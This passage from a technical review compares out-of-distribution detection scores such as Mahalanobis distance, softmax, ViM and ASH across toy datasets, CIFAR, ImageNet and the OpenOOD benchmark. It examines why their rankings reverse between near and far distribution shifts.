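How well Mahalanobis distance performs relative to softmax depends on the training set, the network and the length of training. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that ranking reversals are more than accidents of set-up that better tuning would remove. Their simplest evidence needs no neural network. They built two datasets of points in the plane, trained a linear classifier on each, and compared its maximum softmax probability with the distance to the nearest training point.

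### Two datasets in the plane

The first dataset has three round clusters along the diagonal, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both coordinates. One known class has 100 points around (−10, −10), the other has 100 around (−2, −2), and the 40 novel points are around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's decision boundary crosses the diagonal between the two known classes, near (−6, −6) if it is halfway between them.

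With two classes, a linear classifier's confidence depends only on an input's distance from the boundary, and rises with that distance. If the boundary is halfway between the known classes, their centres are about 5.7 units from it and the novel centre is about 17.7. The classifier is therefore more confident about every novel point than about any known one, so softmax has an AUROC of 0%. Energy and maximum logit would also fail if the two logits are opposite in sign, as in the cat-and-dog example. Distance works because the novel cluster is about 12 units from the nearest class, while known test points usually have a training point within a fraction of a unit.

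The second dataset is sparser. One known class has nine points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5), plus six stray points clustered around (−0.8, −0.8). The other has fifteen points evenly spaced on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). Ten novel points surround (0, 0), between the strays and the decision boundary. Half the known points are for training and half for testing.

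Here the novel points are closer to the boundary than any known point, so softmax separates them perfectly. But they are only about one unit from the strays. Neighbouring points on the circles are 1.7 units apart in the first class and 1.0 in the second, and moving half the points to the test set widens the gaps between the remaining training points. Many known test points are therefore further from their nearest training point than the novel points are from theirs.

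| Score | AUROC, first dataset (far) | AUROC, second dataset (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0% | 100% |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 100% | 32.5% |
| Average distance to the points of the nearest class | – | 100% |
| Average distance to all classes | – | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance (calculated) | 100% | About 87% |

Part of the failure on the second dataset comes from relying on a single neighbour. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances within each class before taking the smallest, the stray points no longer determined the score, and the AUROC rose to 100%. Averaging over both classes together gave 0% because the novel points lie between the classes. No single way of pooling the distances was best across real image datasets either. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on a tenth of the data, averaging within the nearest class was the best of the three methods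 on house numbers and the worst on LSUN, a dataset of scenes.

Tajwar and colleagues did not try Mahalanobis distance on the two-dimensional data. The 87% in the table is a separate calculation using the class means and shared covariance of all thirty known points. The strays pull the mean of their class towards the novel points and stretch the covariance in the same direction, so the novel points look less unusual. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes this effect in real features, where outliers in the training data can make Mahalanobis distance less sensitive along high-variance directions. On the toy data, Mahalanobis distance still does worse than softmax on the near shift and better on the far one, so the ranking still reverses with this better distance, though by a smaller margin.

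The linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both labelled every known test point correctly in both datasets, so accuracy doesn't indicate which score to use. The two datasets show that reversals can happen even when nothing is wrong with the tuning, but measuring how often they happen requires real data.

### Sixteen pairs of image datasets

Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested them on seven novel datasets. They excluded pairs of training and novel datasets that shared many classes, which left sixteen pairs. They fixed every setting in advance, so that no score was tuned on novel data, and averaged the results over three runs.

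With the full training data, Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on 14 of the 16 pairs. Its two losses were both near shifts for the network trained on CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs for six of the pairs:

| Known against novel | Full data: Mahalanobis | Full data: softmax | A tenth: Mahalanobis | A tenth: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
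| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 78.1% | 55.3% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against STL-10 | 77.6% | 79.4% | 54.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN | 86.9% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 88.1% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.7% | 86.7% | 72.7% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 95.1% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 60.5% |

The first four rows include far-shift results, which Ren and colleagues did not have for their networks. On the same networks trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance trails softmax by 2.8 points when the novel data is CIFAR-10 but leads by 7.4 when it is house numbers. When the training set is all of CIFAR-10, the ranking does not reverse. Mahalanobis distance leads by 3 points on CIFAR-100, although it was slightly behind on Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet.

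To see how much tuning matters, Tajwar and colleagues also tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on the novel data itself. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, Mahalanobis distance led ODIN by 88.1% to 81.2% before this tuning, but ODIN led by 96.2% to 94.3% afterward. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the best amount of input noise was zero for both methods, so tuning changed nothing and ODIN stayed about three points ahead. Tuning can therefore change the ranking on a far shift, but it does not explain why Mahalanobis distance falls behind on this near one.

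Real detectors also agree far more than the toy ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares score distributions for CIFAR-10 models and finds that energy and Mahalanobis distance rank the novel datasets in much the same order, with altered CIFAR images closest to the known data and butterflies and handwritten digits further away. Both scores have high AUROCs on these datasets. The toy results of 0% and 100% are extremes. In most real reversals, the two scores broadly agree and differ by a few points.

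### With a tenth of the training data

When Tajwar and colleagues retrained on only a tenth of each training set, Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on 7 of the 16 pairs, down from 14. The change is less clear than these counts suggest, because the two scores differ by at most 0.2 points on the six pairs with SVHN as the known data, and three of the seven wins are ties in AUROC that a second metric decided. On the ten CIFAR pairs, Mahalanobis distance went from eight wins to four.

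The gaps between near and far shifts also grew. With less data, Mahalanobis distance on the CIFAR-10 networks trails softmax by 5 points on CIFAR-100 but leads it by 29 on house numbers. With the full data, the ranking did not reverse between the two.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the losses to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so its covariance has 131,328 separate entries, while a tenth of a CIFAR training set is 5,000 images. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains that the estimate becomes unstable unless the samples greatly outnumber the features, and that the matrix has no inverse when there are fewer samples than features.

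If the features are Gaussian, random matrix theory puts the variances estimated from 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions between about 0.46 and 1.74 times the true ones, depending on the direction. With 50,000 samples, the range is 0.81 to 1.21. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so with 5,000 samples it gives some directions more than twice their proper weight.

This error alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 86.9% to 50.9% on LSUN. Tajwar and colleagues also trained the networks on the reduced data, which lowered the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79% to 37%. It's also unclear why house numbers would remain easy to detect with a poor covariance estimate. To support their explanation, they cite a simpler score that averages squared distances to 20 training images per class and needs no covariance. With the full data, this score did worse than Mahalanobis distance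 on 12 of the 16 pairs, but with a tenth of the data it did better on 10.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using text. It takes a model trained on five examples per class and varies only the number of data points used to estimate the covariance, from 60 to about 30,000. Detection was poor with 60 points, which can describe variation in at most 59 directions. Covariance estimation alone can therefore damage the score, at least when data are this scarce.

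The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I$$

Here $D$ is the number of features and $\rho$ runs from 0 (the plain estimate) to 1 (equal weight for every direction). A similar change helps even when data are plentiful. Li and colleagues moved the covariance step by step towards the identity for a ResNet-50 trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet images. Each step made the Gaussians fit the known features worse but raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD's new object classes.

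With so many images, sampling error cannot be the main reason. A more likely reason is the noise that Ren and colleagues traced to low-variance directions on a near shift. Those directions help to detect house numbers, so moving towards the identity might reduce accuracy on far shifts. Li and colleagues show the curve only for ImageNet-OOD, so the size of any loss on far shifts is unknown.

### What the known data leave open

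The best detector depends on a quantity that no amount of known data can supply. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is novel, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{novel})}{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{novel}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

For a fixed $\pi$, this probability rises with the ratio $p(x \mid \text{novel})/p(x \mid \text{known})$. The training data provide information only about the denominator, so a detector fitted on known data alone has to assume something about the numerator, explicitly or implicitly.

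Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The natural score is the distance from 0, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A detector that scores larger values as more novel reaches 92.1%. If the novel mean is −2 instead, the distance score still reaches 85.5%, but the other detector falls to 7.9%.

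Distance from the known data can detect a shift in any direction, but for each direction another score does better. The gap is less than 7 points in one dimension and can be much larger in many dimensions, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any known distribution, there is a novel distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. For example, if all the novel inputs fall in the region the detector accepts as known, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of known inputs misses every novel one and is wrong on 52.5% of an equal mixture. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves related impossibility results, including one for known and novel distributions that overlap, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends this kind of theorem to a wider class of problems.

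These theorems allow the novel data to be as difficult for a detector as possible. They don't imply that real novel inputs are that difficult, and they don't predict which detector will perform best on a given dataset.

### Giving a classifier the novel data

How much do detectors lose by not knowing the novel data? Li and colleagues measured it by training a linear classifier to tell ImageNet features from the features of one novel dataset, and then scoring it on new images from both. Nobody could deploy this classifier, because it needs labelled novel inputs, but its AUROC indicates how much the features reveal. Li and colleagues then divided the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts:

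- Whatever the linear classifier gets wrong they put down to features that look the same for known and novel inputs.
- The improvement from keeping only the principal components that best suit the novel dataset they put down to irrelevant features.
- A remainder has neither explanation.

Irrelevant features account for the average gain of more than 10 points mentioned in the CIFAR discussion. Li and colleagues think that no detector using these features can reduce the first part.

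The score of a classifier trained on the novel data is not strictly the best possible performance, because the classifier is linear. In the second toy dataset, the novel points lie between the two known classes, so any straight line with all the novel points on one side also has one of the classes on that side. A linear classifier scores close to 50% there, while the averaged distance scores 100%. A linear classifier is much harder to beat on real features, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Li and colleagues call it a proxy for the best possible performance.

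More seriously, the classifier may learn to recognise one dataset rather than novelty. The components that Li and colleagues selected did not transfer to other novel datasets, which suggests that this happens. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this on 11 ImageNet networks and 6 kinds of CIFAR-100 network. They fitted one linear classifier to features that included other images from the novel dataset used for testing, and another that saw novel images only from the other novel datasets. They also tested a score that needs no fitting, which compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes.

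| Average AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting on novel data | 89.13% | 80.84% |
| Linear classifier, same novel dataset | 98.91% | 94.51% |
| Linear classifier, other novel datasets only | 91.65% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, most of the apparent gain disappears when the test dataset is new, though about 2.5 points remain. On CIFAR-100, the fitted classifier does worse than the score built without novel images, so fitting on the wrong novel data can be worse than using none.

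The reason is geometric. Let $\Delta$ be the shift from the average known features to the average features of one novel dataset, measured in Mahalanobis units. A linear classifier fitted on that dataset looks along $\Delta$ and separates the groups by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ standard deviations. A classifier fitted on other datasets looks along their average shift instead. If the angle between the two is $\theta$, the separation is only $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$, so the loss is

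$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

For the ImageNet networks, Lee and Kang report an average length of 3.55 and an average cosine of 0.49, which is an angle of about 61 degrees. Those averages imply AUROCs of roughly 99% and 89%, close to the measured 98.91% and 91.65%.

Lee and Kang also found why a classifier fitted to one novel dataset can transfer badly to another. They gave one classifier the distances from an image to each named class, and another the same distances sorted by size, which removed the information about which class was near. With 13 inputs each on ImageNet, the first lost 11.45 points on an unseen dataset and the second lost 2.27. A particular novel dataset tends to lie near particular known classes, and a classifier that can identify those classes learns to detect them instead of novelty. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no loss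 and almost no gain.

This changes how Li and colleagues' error figures should be read. "Irrelevant features" fairly explain some of the error on a given dataset. But on ImageNet, a detector that must handle datasets it hasn't been fitted to seems to have perhaps 2 or 3 points to gain from this kind of training, not 10.

### Larger models and training on outliers

Better features should help with any kind of novel data, and they do to some extent. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pre-trained without labels on images from the internet. With the threshold set at 5% false alarms, maximum softmax missed 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD with a standard ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the large transformer. Even with the transformer's features, the linear classifier that had seen ImageNet-OOD fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Selecting components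 again closed much of the remaining gap, so the features of larger models still contain directions that make detection worse.

Their survey of 54 models is a reason to be careful with claims about scale. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, softmax's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost in line with accuracy. Above that, the pre-training data mattered more, and models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k outperformed the others. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so those models had already trained on the "novel" classes. The same concern applies to Fort and colleagues' CIFAR results.

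Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give equal probability to every class on a set of outlier images. Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from TIN-597, a set of small photographs. Detection improved on most of their novel datasets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Outlier exposure also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% when the style of the images changed (covariate shift).

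Another experiment added an explicit "none of these" class. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on outliers helps a network reject inputs similar to those outliers, so it is useful when the designer can guess what kind of novel input will arrive.

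Adding a feature-distance score to a logit-based one requires no outliers. Li and colleagues' simple sum of Mahalanobis distance and softmax helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. *CORE* (2026) reports that its own combination has the best average over five settings.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong things. Feature-distance scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

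Their evidence about logit-based scores is strong. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the classifier unsure for a reason unrelated to novelty. Logit-based scores separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, a ResNet-50 is often very confident about images of stripes, a texture it never learned, and logit-based scores detect them about as well as chance. On average across 14 models and three novel datasets, softmax misses 66.5% of novel images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

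In the same data, two logit-based scores also switch rank. With the standard ResNet-50, maximum logit misses 80.4% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, while softmax misses 77.4%. On textures, maximum logit misses 54.4% and softmax misses 66.2%. All four ResNets in the comparison show this pattern, so reversals do not come only from differences between features and logits.

Yet a detector can identify novel inputs well even if it doesn't measure novelty directly. In Balachandran's tests, Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.9%, matching a linear classifier that had the labels. Fine-tuned transformers score above 99% even on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. When the features capture what makes an input novel and the known inputs form tight groups, distance from those groups is an excellent sign of novelty. Pre-training helps create these conditions.

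The evidence that the failures are confined to near shifts is weaker than it looks. Balachandran found that the gap between the labelled classifier and the best unsupervised detector ranged from almost nothing to 28.7 points, and was largest for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware. The comparison is loose because the labelled classifier worked from a summary of how the network reacts when parts of it are switched off. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as the novel data get nearer, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran withdrew this claim after noticing that the measure of nearness was itself a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

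Li and colleagues are right that good benchmark results don't guarantee good results on other novel data, as the theorems and toy datasets suggest. However, they go further than their results support when they call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, because they treat every missed change of distribution as an error. In one of their examples, BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fails to flag about 95% of the sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, which is no better than chance. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, using sentences from image captions. If the model labels those pairs correctly, a user who wants to catch its mistakes has no reason to flag them.

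## The OpenOOD benchmark: twenty scores on near and far images

Most of the comparisons so far involve two or three scores, on networks that different teams trained in different ways. OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, runs 20 scores on the same networks and reports each score's AUROC separately for near and far data. None of the 20 requires retraining the classifier. The benchmark has four parts:

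| Training set | Near datasets | Far datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

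ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of ImageNet-21K. NINCO is a smaller, hand-picked set, and OpenImage-O comes from a separate photo collection. The AUROC for a group is the average over its datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 three times, but the ResNet-50 is a single public network, so the ImageNet-1K results have no error bars.

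OpenOOD sorted the novel datasets for ImageNet, but not those for CIFAR, by how poorly detectors did on them. A reversal that appears only on ImageNet could therefore come partly from the sorting.

Tuning is another possible source of bias. Maximum softmax and maximum logit have nothing to tune, but other scores do, such as nearest-neighbour distance, which needs a value for $k$. OpenOOD chooses these settings with a small validation set that includes novel images. For ImageNet these images come from OpenImage-O, a far dataset, and for CIFAR they come from Tiny ImageNet, a near one. They are separate from the test images, but tuning on them may still favour far data on ImageNet.

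### Which scores change places

KL matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with a typical set of probabilities for each class. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. ASH deletes most of an input's features and changes the rest before computing the logits. These are the AUROCs of these three scores and five others, with each score's rank among the eight in brackets:

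| Score | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17% (1) | 95.74% (1) | 78.20% (5) | 80.58% (4) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99% (2) | 86.38% (6) | 80.15% (4) | 82.92% (1) |
| KL matching | 76.64% (3) | 87.60% (5) | 76.56% (6) | 76.24% (7) |
| Maximum logit | 76.46% (4) | 89.57% (4) | 81.05% (1) | 79.67% (5) |
| Maximum softmax | 76.02% (5) | 85.23% (7) | 80.27% (2) | 77.76% (6) |
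| ViM | 72.08% (6) | 92.68% (2) | 74.98% (7) | 81.70% (3) |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.10% (7) | 90.18% (3) | 80.18% (3) | 82.40% (2) |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44% (8) | 74.25% (8) | 58.69% (8) | 69.39% (8) |

On ImageNet-1K, ViM rises from sixth on near data to second on far data, and nearest neighbour rises from seventh to third. Relative Mahalanobis distance drops from second to sixth. The order of the top five scores on near data means little, because they are within 2.2 points of each other. But relative Mahalanobis distance leads ViM by 4.9 points on near data and trails it by 6.3 on far data.

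The CIFAR-100 results confirm only part of this. ViM again does much better on far data, leading softmax by 3.9 points there but trailing it by 5.3 on near data. Since the CIFAR groups don't depend on any detector's results, the sorting can't explain this reversal. Tuning probably doesn't explain it either, because here the validation images come from a near dataset.

On CIFAR-100, relative Mahalanobis distance moves in the opposite direction, from fourth in AUROC on near data to first of all 20 scores on far data. Its ranking against maximum logit reverses between near and far data on both training sets, but in opposite directions. On ImageNet-1K it leads by 0.5 points on near data and trails by 3.2 on far data, while on CIFAR-100 it trails by 0.9 on near data and leads by 3.3 on far data. So choosing relative Mahalanobis distance for near shifts would be a poor rule, even though Ren and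 colleagues designed it for them.

The other two parts of the benchmark help to separate regular patterns from accidents. This table gives each score's lead over softmax in points of AUROC, first on near data and then on far data:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +2.6 / +2.2 | −0.1 / +4.6 | −1.8 / +3.0 | −4.9 / +5.0 |
| ViM | +0.7 / +2.8 | −5.3 / +3.9 | −4.7 / +1.1 | −3.9 / +7.5 |
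| Relative Mahalanobis | +1.8 / +1.5 | −0.1 / +5.2 | −0.8 / −2.1 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| ASH | −12.8 / −12.2 | −2.1 / +2.8 | −1.0 / +3.8 | +2.2 / +10.5 |
| Mahalanobis | −3.8 / −1.0 | −21.6 / −8.4 | −21.4 / −15.4 | −20.6 / −11.0 |

Nearest neighbour and ViM beat softmax on far data in all four parts. On near data they beat it only with CIFAR-10, though nearest neighbour is practically level with softmax on CIFAR-100. Nearest neighbour's near result gets steadily worse from 10 classes to 1,000. More classes might crowd the feature space and leave less room between them for a new class, but this is only a guess because the images and networks also change across the table.

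### Evidence against a simple rule

In OpenOOD's group averages, plain Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax on all four near groups and all four far groups, so the ranking of these two scores never reverses. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tajwar and colleagues, who found that Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on 14 of 16 dataset pairs with ResNet-34 networks. The networks and training recipes differ, and Mahalanobis distance is evidently more sensitive to such differences than softmax.

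Mahalanobis results depend on which features the detector uses. According to the appendix by Zhang and colleagues, the entry in these tables uses only the last features before the classification layer. A separate entry combines several layers, as in Lee and colleagues' original full method, and does even worse in all eight groups. On ImageNet-1K it scores 49.67% on near data and 67.52% on far data. Lee and colleagues found that extra layers helped, but they chose the layer weights using images from the same novel dataset they tested on. OpenOOD does not allow this, which may explain part of the difference.

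Relative Mahalanobis distance beats the plain version in all eight groups, by 2.5 to 21.6 points. In the earlier simulation, the plain version won when the novel inputs differed from the training data along directions that all classes share. OpenOOD's far datasets evidently don't differ enough along those directions for the plain version to win.

The strongest argument against expecting reversals is that scores that do well on near data also tend to do well on far data. Zhang and colleagues plotted near against far results for ImageNet-1K and found them roughly proportional, with near results improving more slowly. Across the 19 scores with ImageNet-1K results, the correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.90.

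Most of that correlation comes from four scores that do badly on both groups: the two Mahalanobis entries, Gram matrices and RankFeat, a method that simplifies the network's feature maps. Their near AUROCs are between 50% and 62%, while the other 15 are between 71% and 78%. Among those 15, the rank correlation between near and far is −0.17. ASH and ReAct, which caps unusually large features, are first and second on both groups. Among the remaining 13, the rank correlation is −0.81.

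Leaving out the two winners after seeing the results exaggerates the negative relationship. But even with them included, the positive correlation is gone. Far results can identify a detector that fails at everything, but they are little help in predicting which of the reasonably good detectors will do best on near data.

### ASH and the network it runs on

ASH is the clearest case of a score that leads on both kinds of shift, so its mechanism is worth a closer look. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions. All of them start by setting the smallest $p$% of an input's features to zero. One version stops there. Another, ASH-B, gives all the surviving features the same value, chosen so that their total equals the total before pruning. A third, ASH-S, multiplies the survivors by

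$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ is the sum afterwards. The final layer then computes logits from the changed features, and the detector takes their energy score.

Pruning 80% of the made-up feature vector (10, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) keeps only the 10 and the 4. The sum falls from 20 to 14, so ASH-S multiplies both remaining values by $e^{20/14} \approx 4.2$ and gets about 42 and 17. ASH-B sets both to 10.

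With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, energy alone averaged 86.17% AUROC over four far datasets. Pruning raised this to 89.04%, and both ASH-B and ASH-S reached about 95%. Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks represent an input in more detail than the task needs, and that removing the excess helps detection. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiments mainly show that ASH works on that network.

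None of those four datasets is a near shift, so ASH's first place on OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet-1K is a success on a kind of data that Djurisic and colleagues hadn't used. ASH does not repeat this success with smaller networks. On ImageNet-200, it has the best far AUROC of all 20 scores but is one point behind softmax on near data. On CIFAR-10, it trails softmax by more than 12 points on both groups, although Djurisic and colleagues found it 4 points ahead on six far datasets with a different CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet-101.

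Their comparison also contains a warning about treating far data as one category. It includes plain Mahalanobis distance on two networks trained on the same ImageNet images, with figures from the 2021 paper that introduced ReAct:

| Far dataset | ResNet-50: Mahalanobis | ResNet-50: softmax | MobileNetV2: Mahalanobis | MobileNetV2: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 52.65% | 87.74% | 81.00% | 85.32% |
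| SUN (scenes) | 42.41% | 80.86% | 86.33% | 77.10% |
| Places (scenes) | 41.79% | 79.76% | 83.63% | 76.27% |
| Textures | 85.01% | 79.61% | 33.06% | 77.30% |

On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance beats softmax only on textures. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, it beats softmax only on scenes and does much worse than chance on textures. The ranking of the two methods reverses between far datasets and again between networks, and averaging over the far datasets would hide both reversals.

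### Vision transformers

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, trained only on ImageNet-1K. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on both transformers. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. Linderman and colleagues also found both versions of Mahalanobis distance among the best scores for vision transformers.

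The transformers were also more accurate classifiers, at about 81% against 76% for the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues had expected this to improve detection but saw no clear improvement. They suspect that most scores suit convolutional networks because researchers developed them on such networks. If so, the ranking in the ImageNet-1K table partly reflects the type of network used to develop the scores.

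Pre-training on more data also affected the results. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features did better than the ordinary transformer on both near and far data. CLIP, without any training on ImageNet's labels, was much better on far data but had no clear advantage on near data. Only maximum softmax and maximum logit were compatible with CLIP in that test, so it doesn't show how feature-distance scores would rank with CLIP.

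### New classes or new styles

Far datasets usually differ from the training set in source and style as well as in class. Each of OpenOOD's near groups includes a dataset from the same source as the training images, which keeps the difference in style small. Scores such as ViM might therefore do better on far data because they are sensitive to style, without being any better at detecting new classes.

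Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a dataset, *ImageNet-OOD*, to separate the two. They started from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's, and removed everything that might overlap with a known class. They first removed broader and narrower versions of known classes, because a class such as "frozen dessert" can contain pictures of the known class "ice cream". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, to avoid pairs such as violin and viola that people can hardly tell apart in photographs. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 new classes.

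For covariate shift they used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of known classes. They split both datasets into 100 groups by distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network's features. At similar distances, newer scores such as ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. In one example, enlarging a picture of an ostrich did not change the classifier's prediction but moved the ViM and ReAct scores far towards novel.

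Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on 13 networks and report that the newer scores hardly improved on softmax at finding new classes. They attribute much of the apparent progress on older benchmarks to known images that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence is often low on these images, which counts as a false alarm if the only goal is to find new classes. A score that treats them as ordinary gets a higher AUROC without detecting more images from new classes.

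This result supports the suspicion about style, but may not hold for unfamiliar animals. Yang and colleagues removed every living thing from their dataset to avoid confusing category names. Hundreds of ImageNet's classes are animals, and an unfamiliar animal is about the most typical near shift.

OpenOOD has a different test of the same question. Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ImageNet-1K test set and counted them as known. Some are blurred or otherwise corrupted, some are ImageNet-R's renditions, and the rest come from a newer collection of ordinary photographs. The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for softmax and two newer scores, SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class, and GradNorm, which uses gradients of the final layer:

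| Score | Near: ordinary known images | Near: shifted images added | Far: ordinary known images | Far: shifted images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |

On near data, adding the shifted images reverses the order of the three scores. The AUROC for a mixed set of known images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. Each score's AUROC on the shifted images alone can therefore be calculated from the table, using the set's 45,000 ordinary test images and about 50,000 shifted ones as weights. Softmax ranks a near novel image above a shifted known image only about 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and GradNorm does so about 53% of the time. Both scores thus rate a drawing of a known class about as novel as a photograph of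 a new but similar one.

When shifted images count as known, SHE and GradNorm lose 7 or 8 points on far data, while softmax loses 13. They should lose more than softmax if their far results came from a special sensitivity to style, so style sensitivity can't be a general explanation for success on far shifts. It is still a good candidate for ViM and ReAct, which Yang and colleagues tested directly.

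The shifted images also cut the network's accuracy on known images from 76% to 54%, so some of softmax's extra false alarms must be on images the network mislabels. Whether those false alarms count as errors depends on what the detector is for.

### A near split with a trained class in it

Near benchmarks can also be built incorrectly. Balachandran audited a detector that switches off random parts of a document classifier and measures how the classifier's internal representation changes. On one near split, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, because the supposedly novel class consisted of memos, which were also in the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as failure.

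Balachandran removed the memos from the training data, retrained the classifier and ran the same test again. Averages over five runs were:

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off parts of the network | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.4% | 92.4% |

The mistake also changed a ranking, since nearest neighbour led Mahalanobis distance by 7.9 points on the faulty split but trailed it by 1.3 on the corrected one. Anyone who compared the faulty result on near images with a sound result on far images could have reported a ranking reversal caused only by the data error.

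When this error occurs, a linear classifier with access to the labels separates the trained class almost perfectly, because the network learned to separate it, while detectors without labels do poorly. Balachandran turned this pattern into a test and tried it on 52 splits of CIFAR data. The test flagged 18 of the 20 splits with a deliberate leak and one of the 32 without. The search of 24 standard pairs mentioned earlier used the same test and flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which was a hard pair rather than a leak. The audit did not cover near datasets on the scale of ImageNet, so SSB-hard and NINCO still need to be checked this way.

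### Newer results and different training

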